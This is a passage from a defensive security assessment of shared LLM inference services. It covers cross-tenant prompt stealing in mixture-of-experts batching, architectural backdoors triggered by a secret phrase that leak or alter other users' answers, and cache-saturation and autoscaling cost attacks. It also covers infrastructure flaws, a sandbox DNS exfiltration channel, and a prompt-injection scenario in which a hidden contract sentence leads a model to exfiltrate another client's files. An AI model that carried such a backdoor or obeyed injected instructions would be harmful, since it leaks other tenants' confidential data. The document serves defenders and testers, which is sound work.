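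In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) went further and recovered the victim's text. They attacked a model with *expert-choice routing*, in which each expert picks the tokens it rates highest from the whole batch. The attacker arranges for an expert to have one place left and sends a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie and whichever comes first in the batch gets the place. The attacker runs the batch twice, swapping the order the second time, and a change in the output confirms the guess.

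Both attacks need conditions that an ordinary customer can't easily create:

| | Changing an answer | Recovering a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral with an added limit on each expert | The first two layers of Mixtral, changed to expert-choice routing |
| Control of the batch | All other requests, with the victim's placed last | The position of every request, with the victim's text repeated each time |
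| Knowledge | The model's output scores | A full copy of the model |
| Result | One wrong answer; one of two similar sums also went wrong | 996 of 1,000 common English words, using only letters and spaces as guesses |

Mixtral's default implementation doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so the first attack doesn't work on it. The second attack took about 100 queries per letter, so to recover a ten-letter word, the victim would have to send the same text about a thousand times, each time in the same batch as the attacker's queries. Yona and colleagues call their attack infeasible against real systems for now.

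Neither study tested vLLM or SGLang. With continuous batching, the mix of requests can change with every token. A developer with several accounts might supply most of a lightly used replica's batch at night, but couldn't control the batch's order or make the hospital repeat a prompt. The model and the code that runs it determine whether experts have a capacity limit, so the assessor should check both for every mixture-of-experts model. The provider's own model doesn't use experts.

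The simplest remedy is to remove the limit, although this uses more memory and computation. Otherwise, Hayes and colleagues recommend shuffling the batch or giving experts more spare capacity. For sensitive requests, an operator can also run the model twice, with the batch in a different order each time, and investigate if the answers differ substantially.

### Models altered to carry data between requests

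An attacker who can change a model before the provider installs it can build in a weakness rather than look for an accidental one. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave a model a few extra operations that do nothing until a prompt begins with a secret phrase. The attacker then sends that phrase as an ordinary customer. Depending on the version of the backdoor, the model gives the attacker the answer meant for another user in the same batch, replaces that answer with one the attacker wants, or steers the answer's content.

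The first two work every time because the model copies memory from one position in the batch to another. Steering is less reliable. Küchler and colleagues used it to make three small models repeat the user's prompt, which would expose the question as well as the answer. With the best choice of layer, this succeeded for 93% to 100% of test prompts, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, so the method is better suited to obtaining any patient's notes than a particular patient's.

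The hard part of this attack is changing the model's operations. An adapter that contains only weights can't add operations, so the provider's developers couldn't plant this backdoor by uploading one unless loading the file also ran code. The backdoor is more likely to come from a converted or customized copy of a model that the provider downloads from a public site.

Küchler and colleagues also built the Batch Isolation Checker, which labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation in the model. A model fails if any user's output depends on another user's input. The checker works without knowing the secret phrase, and a pass proves mathematically that the model keeps users' data separate for the input sizes examined.

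Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. It proved 361 safe and found leakage in 269. The other 1,050 received neither result, which can happen if the checker has no rule for one of a model's operations. The 269 leaking models used *dynamic quantization*, which stores numbers less precisely to save computation, and chose the scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. One user's unusual input could therefore change the rounding of everyone else's. These models hadn't been tampered with, and Küchler and colleagues think the leakage would be difficult to exploit.

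The checker works on ONNX models with fixed input sizes and doesn't yet cover models whose operations are determined as they run. A provider whose engine runs models from ordinary program code can't apply the checker directly, but can still get weights from the original publisher, use the engine's own code for the model, and have someone review any code that comes with a download.

### Why operators blame the model

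People expect language models to make mistakes, and a corrupted answer looks like one. Suppose a nurse reports that a summary left out a drug. The provider's support staff run the same prompt again, alone, and get a correct summary. They would probably conclude that the model had hallucinated, although an engine fault that affects only requests processed together would also disappear when the prompt ran alone. The server's records wouldn't help, because they would show a successful request.

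Evidence of interference may be scarce, as two customers' complaints show. In Groq Community's *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer of the model-serving company Groq reported consistent output with up to four simultaneous users and "hallucinations" above that. In *DeepSeek-V3.1 output text similar*, zhouze1008 suspected that another company, SambaNova, was mixing up the outputs of simultaneous requests. SambaNova's staff replied that they didn't store prompts and asked for examples. Neither complaint establishes a cause. A provider can protect privacy by not storing prompts and still record each request's arrival time, length, adapter and replica, which would let it recreate the overlap between requests using harmless text.

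### Testing before release

A test of overlapping requests should use the engine version, settings and adapters that the provider intends to release. The provider can run it on a separate replica with invented prompts:

| Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Run each prompt alone, beside ordinary requests, and under heavy load, all at temperature 0 | The answer changes at a token that wasn't nearly tied |
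| Put a different random string in each test tenant's prompt | One tenant's string appears in another's answer |
| Run the same batch in several orders | An answer depends on the order by more than rounding can explain |
| Mix adapters and prompt lengths, fill the cache, and cancel requests at different stages | The server crashes, hangs or fails to free memory |
| Send unusual but permitted settings from one account | Other accounts' first tokens arrive much later |

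If answers differ, the engine team can repeat the run in batch-invariant mode. If the difference disappears, rounding is the likely cause. However, vLLM's *[Feature]: Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* listed prefix caching support as still to be added, so a provider that relies on the cache also needs to test in its normal mode.

As with the cache test, a few clean runs prove little. If a fault appears in 11 of 200 runs, there is about a one in three chance that 20 runs will all miss it. It takes 53 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These tests also won't reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, since the engine team wouldn't know to type it.

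Zhao and colleagues found the faults in eight-hour runs with a model of half a billion parameters, small enough to process many sequences quickly. The provider could do the same overnight before each engine upgrade, then replay the most suspicious sequences on its production model. If a sequence fails there, the engine team should keep the old version in service and send the sequence privately to the engine's developers.

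## Assessing overload and cost attacks on scheduling and automatic scaling

An attacker can slow down other tenants using only valid requests that need more memory or computing time than the provider planned for. This attack, listed as scheduler saturation in the third entry of the provider's register, doesn't require a fault in the engine. The same requests can also increase the provider's costs, because the autoscaler responds to load by adding replicas.

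### Forcing long answers

Some latency attacks use strange-looking text, which the attacker has optimized on a copy of the model, to force long answers, while others just ask for something long. Wang and colleagues found that plain requests took 100 to 500 times fewer resources to prepare than optimized text and produced answers of similar length. In 1,000 trials on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, the answers were on average 11.8 times as long as the prompts.

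These attacks mostly slow the attacker's own requests, because continuous batching keeps other requests moving. Even when hostile requests made up 50 to 75% of the load, they raised other users' time to first token by only about 3 to 5.7%. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with 16 places in the batch and prompts that take 100 ms to process, each hostile request delays a new request by at most about 6 ms, however long the attacker's answer becomes. The calculation assumes that the server has free cache memory and isn't already close to its limit.

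### Filling the cache memory

A request frees its place in the batch as soon as it ends, but until then its share of the KV cache grows with every token. When the memory runs out, vLLM's default scheduler hurts other tenants in two ways.

First, it stops admitting requests. It takes the waiting requests in order of arrival, and if the first one needs more blocks than are free, it doesn't check the rest. A nurse's short question can therefore wait behind a developer's long prompt even though the question would fit.

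Second, it evicts requests that are already running. Each running request needs another block every 16 tokens. When none is free, vLLM removes the most recently admitted request, discards its cache and puts it at the front of the queue. When that request returns, the engine has to reprocess the prompt and everything the model had written. Evicting one of the hospital's requests after 500 tokens of answer means reprocessing 2,500 tokens, which would take about 175 ms at the speed Addagada measured. The attacker can trigger an eviction by using one more block, and can do it again as soon as the request returns.

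Wang and colleagues combined both effects in an attack called Fill and Squeeze. It fills the cache with long answers, then uses shorter ones to keep the server at the point where it has to evict. They ran vLLM 0.11.2 on a server with L40S GPUs, which have 48 GB of memory each, and used one GPU for the main comparison. Honest users sent short instructions at random intervals. The table gives honest users' average time to first token over five runs:

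| Model | No attack | Most damaging earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze with plain requests | Fill and Squeeze with optimized requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

The paper's abstract and introduction give a slowdown of 20 to 280 times, but this range compares the new attack with earlier ones, so it depends on which earlier attack is chosen. The main results compare the plain-request version with no attack, and give slowdowns of 75 times on Qwen3-8B, 742 times on Gemma3-12B and 68 times on the DeepSeek model. Compared with the most damaging earlier attack in the table, plain requests were about six times worse on Qwen3-8B and nine times worse on Gemma3-12B, but less harmful on the DeepSeek model.

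An operator should plan around waiting times in seconds, including the longest waits, which averages understate. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of honest users' requests waited 400 seconds or more under the plain-request attack. That attack used 180 requests, which would have cost 75 cents at the prices Wang and colleagues used.

The table also shows that continuous batching doesn't contain every long-answer attack. Engorgio, an earlier attack, sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B without causing any evictions or longer waits. LoopLLM sent only 295 requests but caused 1,104 evictions and made honest users wait twelve times as long. The figure of 3 to 5.7% applies only while memory is free.

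### How many long requests fill a GPU

The cache memory that one token needs is

2 × layers × (key-value heads) × (head dimension) × (bytes per number)

Qwen3-8B's published configuration has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 2 bytes per number, that gives

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB per token.

In the experiment, vLLM could use 90% of the GPU's 48 GB, or 43.2 GB. The model's 8.2 billion parameters take up 16.4 GB, which leaves at most 26.8 GB for the cache, enough for about 180,000 tokens. The attack's longest answers were 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so about 45 requests at the shorter length or 23 at the longer would fill the cache. The engine also needs working memory, so the true numbers are slightly lower.

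On one of the hypothetical provider's replicas, ten different prompts of the maximum length leave only 480 blocks free. The ten answers fill those blocks once each has grown by 768 tokens, which takes 23 seconds at an invented speed of 30 ms per token. The engine then starts evicting. Doing the same to all six replicas takes 60 prompts, which cost $3.84 and fit within the limits of three developer accounts.

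### What makes saturation easier or harder

An attacker can't see how full the cache is, but the gaps between the tokens of an answer get longer as the cache fills. Wang and colleagues trained a program to estimate cache use from these gaps, with training data from a server that had the same model and type of GPU as the target. The program identified the correct band of cache use, out of ten, 87% of the time. On a commercial service with a much larger model, a version trained on that service's own data was right 77% of the time, falling to 68% when a router alternated between two replicas. The researchers observed the commercial service but didn't attack it, so nobody has yet shown the full attack working against several replicas behind a gateway.

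Hiding the timing, for example by sending answers in larger pieces, makes the attack less efficient but doesn't prevent it. When the attackers filled the cache without any feedback, honest users of Qwen3-8B still waited 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.1 seconds under the full attack.

More memory helps the defender, and spreading the model over eight GPUs neutralized an attack of fixed strength. Busy periods help the attacker because legitimate requests already occupy part of the cache. In a test with recorded traffic, this effect cut the attack's cost by 40%. Short answers also protect the service. Llama-3.1-8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens and tended to finish early, showed no increase in time to first token.

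SGLang is also vulnerable to overload attacks. It reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so it can stop admitting requests while memory is still free. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM made honest users wait 267 seconds on average, compared with 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. A provider that changes engines should therefore repeat its overload tests, including the crude ones.

### Limits that grow with the number of replicas

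A request limit works only if the system counts an account's requests across all replicas. If each replica keeps its own count and allows an account 60 requests a minute, the account can send 240 a minute across 4 replicas and 960 across 16. The limit therefore loosens as the autoscaler adds replicas in response to an attack. Likewise, a cap of 20 open requests on each replica allows 80 in total across 4 replicas and 320 across 16.

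The provider applies its limits at the gateway, which avoids the problem as long as the gateway has a single count. If the provider runs several copies of the gateway for reliability, the copies need a shared counter, which adds a lookup to every request. The provider also has to decide whether the gateway should refuse all requests when the counter fails, which turns a small fault into an outage, or admit them all without a limit.

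Dividing the limit among replicas is simpler but hurts honest tenants. With 16 replicas, each would allow fewer than four requests a minute. A router that looks for reusable cache blocks tends to send a tenant's requests to the same replica, so the tenant would reach that limit almost immediately. To check the counting, an operator can send requests steadily from one test account at the lowest and highest number of replicas. The number accepted per minute should be the same in both cases.

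### When one tenant's limit affects another

Gateways often stop sending requests to a server for a few seconds after it returns an error. This *cooldown* keeps tenants from retrying a broken server, but a tenant can also trigger it. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates two ways to do this on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway.

In one experiment, each tenant could send 15 requests a minute, but the two main servers accepted only six each. One tenant sent 14, which was within its allowance but above the servers' combined limit of 12. The gateway put servers into cooldown, and another tenant's traffic moved from a US server to an EU one. If the hospital's contract required patient data to stay in one region, such a move would breach it, and a gateway that enforced the requirement would have to refuse the hospital's requests instead.

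The other method didn't use the servers' capacity. The attacker first used up its own allowance, then sent two more requests that carried the servers' internal identifiers. The gateway refused both but recorded the refusals as server failures, which sent the other tenant to a backup. The attacker has to know those identifiers, which Gao and colleagues gave the attacker in their tests.

A cooldown can outlast both the attack and the shortage that triggered it. In tests on simulated servers, the other tenant's outage lasted 12 times as long as the attack traffic when the cooldown was five seconds, and 98 times as long when it was 40 seconds.

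Gao and colleagues propose keeping a separate cooldown record for each tenant when a server reports that it has reached its rate limit, while still sharing records of genuine server faults. In five pairs of runs, this reduced the number of the other tenant's requests diverted after recovery from 54 out of 60 to none. However, servers whose shared quota has run out receive extra traffic, because each tenant finds this out separately. A gateway also needs to ensure that it never counts its own refusals as server failures.

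### Making the provider pay for idle replicas

The measurement that controls the autoscaler determines whether saturation causes only delays or also costs the provider money. If the provider's autoscaler counts requests, 60 long prompts barely raise the count, and the tenants wait. If it measures queue length or cache use, it adds up to six more replicas. The tenants still wait three minutes for these to start, and the provider then pays for them.

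An attacker can increase the cost by sending traffic in bursts. In this *Yo-Yo* attack, each burst lasts long enough to trigger new replicas, and the attacker then pauses until they are gone. Ben David and Bremler-Barr tested this in *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (2021) on a simple web server in Google's cloud. They sent 20 times the normal traffic for ten minutes, paused for twenty, and repeated this. The cluster grew from 4 machines to 32. After each burst, the extra replicas stayed for another five minutes, and the extra machines for ten minutes after that.

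Suppose a replica costs the hypothetical provider $4 an hour and the autoscaler keeps it for 15 minutes after the load falls. A five-minute burst that adds six replicas costs about $8. Repeating it every 20 minutes keeps all six running and costs $576 a day, although the attacker is active only a quarter of the time. The maximum of twelve replicas prevents the cost from rising further.

An attacker would pay about $11 in fees to keep 60 long prompts running for five minutes, with answers of 4,000 tokens each. That would cover the provider's extra $8 and leave it with a small surplus. The attack makes financial sense only with a stolen card or key, free credit or a flat-rate plan. The assessor should compare the cheapest way to obtain tokens with the cost of the replicas those tokens trigger. Delays to the hospital need a separate assessment, since the attacker's fees don't compensate for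 them.

The cloud company's billing rules also affect the damage. If it charged for every hour started, a single burst would cost $24. Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) modelled the attacker's and operator's decisions in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* and found cases in which hourly charges gave the operator no reason to remove replicas early. They also found that heavier attack traffic could do less damage per unit of traffic, so the largest burst isn't necessarily the worst case to test.

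They consider the regular Yo-Yo pattern easy to detect and expect more capable attackers to hide their attacks in genuine traffic peaks. As a defence, they made scaling decisions partly random. This reduced per-minute charges to 90.4% of the normal level with almost no lost requests, but they measured that saving under ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how much the method would save during an attack.

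Automatic retries can keep load and costs high for minutes after a burst of hostile requests that lasts a few seconds. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes how these requests remain in the queue after the attacker stops, so new requests wait, time out and return as retries. If the law firm's workflow orchestrator retries three times, one slow question can become four requests. Limiting retries and increasing the delay between them reduce this effect, but some requests that would have succeeded on a quick second try will take longer.

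Separating hostile from honest traffic before scaling would be better than scaling on total traffic. *SPARK* (2026) criticizes threshold-based autoscalers for ignoring this difference and proposes scaling only for traffic that looks legitimate. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) sends suspected attack traffic to decoy servers that don't scale, and initially lowers the maximum number of real servers from five to one during an attack. Its test attack, a scan of a website for hidden directories, is much easier to recognize than a developer with a long document. If the provider cut its servers this way after a false alarm, the defense would cause an outage.

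### Serverless platforms

A *serverless* platform starts a program when a request arrives, charges for the time it runs and shuts it down when it is idle. *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) lists risks of running models this way, including resource exhaustion during slow starts and *denial of wallet*, attacks that inflate the bill.

A language model's weights take so long to load that the hospital's first request after a quiet period might wait a minute even without an attack. The operator can avoid this delay by keeping one replica running at all times, but then pays for the idle hours that serverless hosting was supposed to eliminate.

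Shutting down idle replicas also allows a cost attack with very little traffic. Suppose a platform stops a replica after ten minutes without requests. One short request every nine minutes, or 160 a day, would keep it running. At $4 an hour, that costs $96 a day for each model. A company with a hundred rarely used models could be charged $9,600 a day for too little traffic to trigger a typical per-minute limit. The assessor should therefore calculate the cost per request for the least used model as well as the busiest one.

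### Running up a tenant's bill

A cost attack can also come from outside the service and target a tenant. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines tools that return unnecessarily long results to an AI agent. The attacker must control a tool that the agent already uses, but doesn't need an account with the model provider. Because the agent sends its history to the model with every call, the tenant can pay for the same text many times.

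If a document-search tool added 5,000 useless tokens to the first step of a 40-call task at the law firm, those tokens would be sent again with each of the 39 later calls, adding 195,000 tokens in total. At the provider's price of $2 per million, this would cost the firm an extra 39 cents per task, or $390 for a thousand tasks. To the provider, the increase would look like a good customer using the service more. The firm can cap the length of tool results and remove old ones from the history, but this could remove a clause that the model needs later.

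### What each control costs honest tenants

| Control | What it prevents | What honest tenants lose |
|---|---|---|
| Admission limits on tokens, open requests and answer length | One account filling the cache | Long documents wait, and some answers end early |
| Fair queuing, which gives tenants turns according to the work they have used | One tenant's backlog delaying everyone | Tenants with long prompts may wait much longer |
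| Reserved capacity | Developers using up the hospital's share | Less room for others, or a higher price |
| Spending caps, including a maximum number of replicas | An unlimited bill | Refusals or delays during genuine peaks |

The most useful admission limit for the provider would count the tokens in all of an account's open requests, including the longest answer each could produce. A limit of 72,000 would allow two 32,000-token prompts with answers of up to 4,000 tokens each. Saturating six replicas would then take 30 accounts instead of three. The limit would also stop a developer from submitting twenty 10,000-token reports at once, though they could send them in smaller groups.

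Thirty accounts aren't hard to open, so the provider also needs a joint limit for all self-registered developers. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that limits on each account only slow an attacker with several identities, while a cache quota for the person or company behind those identities can prevent saturation. A joint limit protects the hospital and the law firm, but one attacker can still use up the developers' whole share at the expense of honest developers.

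Fair queuing has the same weakness if every account gets its own turn, since an attacker with forty accounts gets forty turns. It also doesn't free memory that running requests already hold. Letting short requests overtake a long one that doesn't yet fit in memory removes most of the blocking in the queue, but a steady flow of short requests could then delay the law firm's contracts indefinitely unless there is a maximum waiting time.

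Reserving capacity for the hospital would cost little because it needs so little. If its 12,000 daily requests arrive over ten hours and take 15 seconds each, about five are in progress at any moment. A tenth of one replica's cache would be enough, since it holds 13 requests of 2,500 tokens each. But vLLM has no per-tenant cache quota by default, so the provider would have to modify the engine or give the hospital its own replica for $96 a day, plus a backup in case that replica fails.

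Spending caps should vary by tenant. A hard stop suits a new developer account, but on the hospital's account it would let someone who stole the key cut off 400 clinicians by using up the budget. A warning and a phone call, combined with a firm limit on the number of replicas, are safer there.

### Checking the controls with a load test

The provider can test these controls on a separate copy of the service, using invented prompts and the same gateway, engine and autoscaler settings as in production. It should first record normal traffic from test versions of the hospital, the law firm and the developers, then add one kind of pressure at a time:

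| Test | Control it checks | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends the longest permitted prompts, then thirty accounts do | Admission limits | The cache doesn't fill, and the engine doesn't evict the hospital's requests |
| Developers build up a long queue while the law firm sends contracts | Fair queuing | Short requests get through, and no contract exceeds the maximum wait |
| Developers use all the capacity they can get | Reserved capacity | The hospital's time to first token stays within its agreed limit |
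| Load rises and falls repeatedly, with retries switched on | Spending caps | The number of replicas and the bill stay below their maximum |
| Honest traffic doubles for an hour | All of them | The controls refuse few honest requests |

The repeated-load test has to run for several complete cycles of adding and removing replicas. Each cycle takes at least 20 minutes with the provider's settings, so a five-minute test would end before most of the idle cost appeared.

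The results also need a separate line for each tenant. If the hospital sends 2% of all requests and waits 60 seconds for the first token while everyone else waits 0.2 seconds, the overall average is only 1.4 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of all requests get their first token, is still 0.2 seconds.

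## Assessing attacks on the software that deploys models and connects them to tools

An attacker who times a cache or fills a queue has only a tenant's access rights. One who takes over the software that deploys the model gains far more access, usually including access to every tenant's prompts. One way to do this is through an uploaded adapter, the fourth threat in the provider's register. Other attacks start from an open management port, a container image or an engineer's web browser.

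### What control of each orchestrator gives

The hypothetical provider runs the container orchestrator, which starts and stops the provider's programs. The law firm runs the workflow orchestrator, which passes text between the model and the firm's tools.

| Target | With the provider's container orchestrator | With the law firm's workflow orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Copy or replace the base model and every adapter | No access to the files, but the attacker can call the firm's adapter or switch to another model |
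| Credentials | Secrets that programs receive when they start, such as keys to the adapter store and the cloud account | The firm's keys to the model service, the document store and other tools |
| Routing | Send any tenant's requests to a replica that the attacker controls | Send the firm's questions and documents to another model or tool |
| Tenants' data | Prompts and answers on every replica | The firm's questions, documents and tool results, but nothing of the hospital's |

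GPUStack, an open-source program that deploys vLLM or SGLang across several GPU machines, gives its administrators many of the powers in the middle column. KIberblick's *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (2026), an article on a German IT site, explains that an administrator can manage users and models, create permanent API keys, read stored cloud credentials and run their own code.

The security company Intruder scanned the internet and found over 90 exposed instances of platforms for managing AI agents. It reported in The Hacker News that an attacker could have changed the workflows, redirected traffic and read users' data. One instance of the platform Flowise hid its stored passwords from visitors, but a visitor could still have used the tools those passwords unlocked. Intruder sells scans for this kind of exposure, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

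### Files that run code or break the loader

If an uploaded adapter is a pickle file, any code hidden in it runs with all the engine's permissions. Every shared replica loads uploaded adapters, so code in a single file could take over all six and read the hospital's notes.

Engines also use pickle for messages between their own parts. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Igor Stepansky, a researcher at the security company Orca, had found three flaws in how SGLang uses pickle. Two of them let anyone who can reach a particular network port send a pickled message, which SGLang unpacks without requiring a login. A server is vulnerable to these two only if its operator has turned on one of two optional features, for generating images and other media or for splitting work between machines. The third is closer to the adapter threat, because the attacker's code runs when an engineer opens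 a malicious file in a tool for replaying crash records.

LMCache, which lets several model servers share one KV cache, has a similar flaw. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that an attacker can run code on a standalone cache server by sending it a single message. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example Kubernetes configuration opens it to every network the machine is on, so operators who copied the example would be exposed. The project's official container images also run the program with full administrator rights.

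A provider that wants new replicas to start with a full cache might install software like this, but cache salts wouldn't protect the provider from someone running code on the cache server. In vLLM versions before 0.30.0, a malformed salt in one request could also crash an engine connected to LMCache. The provider can prevent this by having its gateway discard any salt a customer sends and calculate its own.

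The provider could accept adapters only in the *safetensors* format, which stores numbers and a description of them but no code. However, a loader can mishandle even a file that contains no code. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computers, had this fault in its loader for GGUF, another model format. According to The Hacker News, Ollama relied on the size stated in a file without checking it, and read past the end of the real data into neighbouring memory. The new model file it produced could contain API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations, and the attacker could then send that file to their own server.

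To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed access to Ollama's upload interface, which has no login unless the operator adds one. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, estimated that it probably affected more than 300,000 servers. In a scan, Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered, which suggests that many Ollama servers are open to strangers.

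The provider should therefore first open each uploaded adapter in a separate checking program that has no access to the network or other tenants' data. That program can compare the declared sizes with the actual length of the file and write a clean copy for the replicas. If an attacker uses a malicious file to take over the checking program, they gain very little, provided that the provider starts a new instance of the program for each file and the engine still validates the copy.

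### Containers around GPUs

A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and limits its access to the rest of the machine, but all containers on a machine share one operating system kernel. Programs in containers also need extra software to use a GPU. On NVIDIA hardware, this is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which works partly by running helper programs on the host machine with full privileges.

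*NVIDIAScape*, a 2025 report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in one of these helpers. The helper accepted settings from the container's image (the package of files from which a container starts), so a malicious image could use them to run code on the host. On a machine shared by several customers, the attacker could then read or change every customer's data and models.

The attack depends mainly on who can choose the container image. The machine doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. On cloud services that let customers run their own containers, any customer could carry out the attack. The hypothetical provider's customers can upload only adapters, so an attacker would have to replace an image in the provider's store or persuade an engineer to run a public one. Malicious code already running inside a replica couldn't use this flaw directly, because the fault occurs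 when a container is created.

Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who can't update can switch off the helper. Sources disagree about the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, while AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists it as the fix. It is safer to check the toolkit's version on each machine.

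Wiz had found a similar escape in the toolkit a year earlier, and says it used other escape flaws to demonstrate access to customer data at the hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Because such flaws recur, it recommends adding at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Running each of the provider's replicas in a virtual machine would protect the host, but tenants would still share the engine inside. To isolate the hospital from other tenants, the provider would also have to give it a separate replica.

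### Management interfaces without a login

Ray is a framework that distributes Python programs over many machines, and some AI services use it to run their models. It is designed to run whatever code its users submit, and for years anyone who could reach its job interface could submit code.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo Security describe in *ShadowRay 2.0* how criminals used open Ray dashboards to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers searched for these dashboards, submitted jobs that looked for cloud credentials, and used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They limited themselves to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the miners were using them. Lumelsky and Elbaz think this campaign may have started in September 2024. They had already seen another group exploit the same weakness in late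 2023, and MITRE ATT&CK includes that first campaign in its catalogue of real attacks.

Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but it had confirmed only a portion of them as vulnerable or compromised. Some were decoys that security researchers had set up.

Ray's developers don't accept that the missing login was a vulnerability, because they designed Ray for use inside a strictly controlled network. Oligo objects that many users ignore this condition. Writing for Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, Saglam (2026) acknowledges in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that every machine and service inside the network boundary is effectively authorized to submit work. If the provider of a shared deployment ran Ray, an attacker who compromised a single replica could therefore submit work to the whole cluster.

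An attacker can also get inside the boundary through an engineer's browser. Saglam describes a second flaw in Ray. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious page in Firefox or Safari, the page could run commands on the laptop. Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in November 2025. Nine months later, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

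Ray now offers a login based on a secret token. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters and version 2.61 for all clusters. This would stop the mining campaign's method unless the attackers stole a token. But the token doesn't expire, and every machine and user in a cluster shares it, so it can't isolate one tenant's jobs from another's.

GPUStack had a login, but a default setting let requests from its own machine bypass it and treated them as coming from the administrator. Many operators run a *reverse proxy*, a program that forwards outside requests, on the same machine, so GPUStack treated requests from the internet as local. KIberblick relays the project's account of an attack on version 2.1.1, in which the intruders used their administrator rights to run code and open a remote connection.

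The GPUStack project released the fixed version in June 2026 and published its warning on July 31. Lee (2026) reports in *Weekly Security Brief* that CISA listed the flaw as exploited on November 9, with another three-day deadline. An operator who waited for CISA's listing before updating would have left the flaw open for about five months after the fix was available. Updating doesn't remove any permanent keys that an intruder has created, so KIberblick advises operators to look for unknown keys, users and backends, and to rebuild a compromised system and replace all its secrets.

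GPUStack 2.2.0, the first fixed version, still had another vulnerability. VulnCheck's *GPUStack Unauthenticated Information Disclosure via Worker Endpoints* reports that versions up to 2.2.1 let anyone who could reach a worker machine read logs containing prompts and answers. An assessor should therefore test what each port exposes after an update, including the ports on worker machines.

### Service identities with too many rights

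Programs, like people, use accounts to access other systems. A program's account is called a *service identity*, and its rights determine how much an attacker gains by taking over the program.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter lets AI agents run code in an isolated environment. BeyondTrust, a security company, found that the service's "sandbox" mode allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a domain name into a network address. An attacker who controls a domain can hide data in the names that a program looks up and send commands back in the replies. BeyondTrust used this method to control the environment from outside, even though it was configured to have no network access.

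According to The Hacker News, BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025, and Amazon replied that the behaviour was intended. Amazon told customers who need complete isolation to filter DNS traffic and use VPC mode, which places the environment in a private network they control. Customers therefore can't rely on a patch and have to change the mode themselves. BeyondTrust's complaint is still reasonable, since a customer who reads "no network access" wouldn't expect data to leave.

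The interpreter's service identity determines what data an attacker could extract. If the identity can open only a folder of test files, the attacker can get only those files. If an engineer has given it access to all the company's storage because that was easier to set up, the same DNS queries could carry customer records out. The assessor should check both the outbound channel and the data the identity can access, because restricting either one reduces the harm.

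### Connectors that accept untrusted content

A *tool connector* links a model to something outside it, such as a document store, a mailbox or a program that runs code. Whatever the tool returns becomes part of the model's prompt, so it can carry a prompt injection.

Suppose the other side in a negotiation sends a law firm a contract with a hidden sentence that tells the model to find another client's files and add their contents to a web search. If the model follows the instruction, the workflow orchestrator runs the search with the firm's access rights. The attack can work only if the connector has access to the other client's files and the workflow can send text outside the firm. The firm can remove both conditions by limiting each task to one client's documents and allowing outbound requests only to approved addresses. These limits are more reliable than a filter for suspicious sentences,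 because adaptive attacks have easily defeated published defences against such instructions.

An attacker can also target the connecting software without involving the model. The LiteLLM gateway let users preview a tool connector before saving it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that anyone with a valid key could use this preview to run commands on the gateway's machine, where LiteLLM stores its keys to model providers. A self-registered developer would have had enough access for this attack.

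Researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker would not need a key if they combined this flaw with one in Starlette, a software library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. vLLM also uses Starlette. CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)* describes how vLLM's use of the library let strangers skip the engine's login in versions before 0.22.0. A provider that treats the gateway's login and the engine's login as two independent barriers should therefore check whether both depend on the same library.

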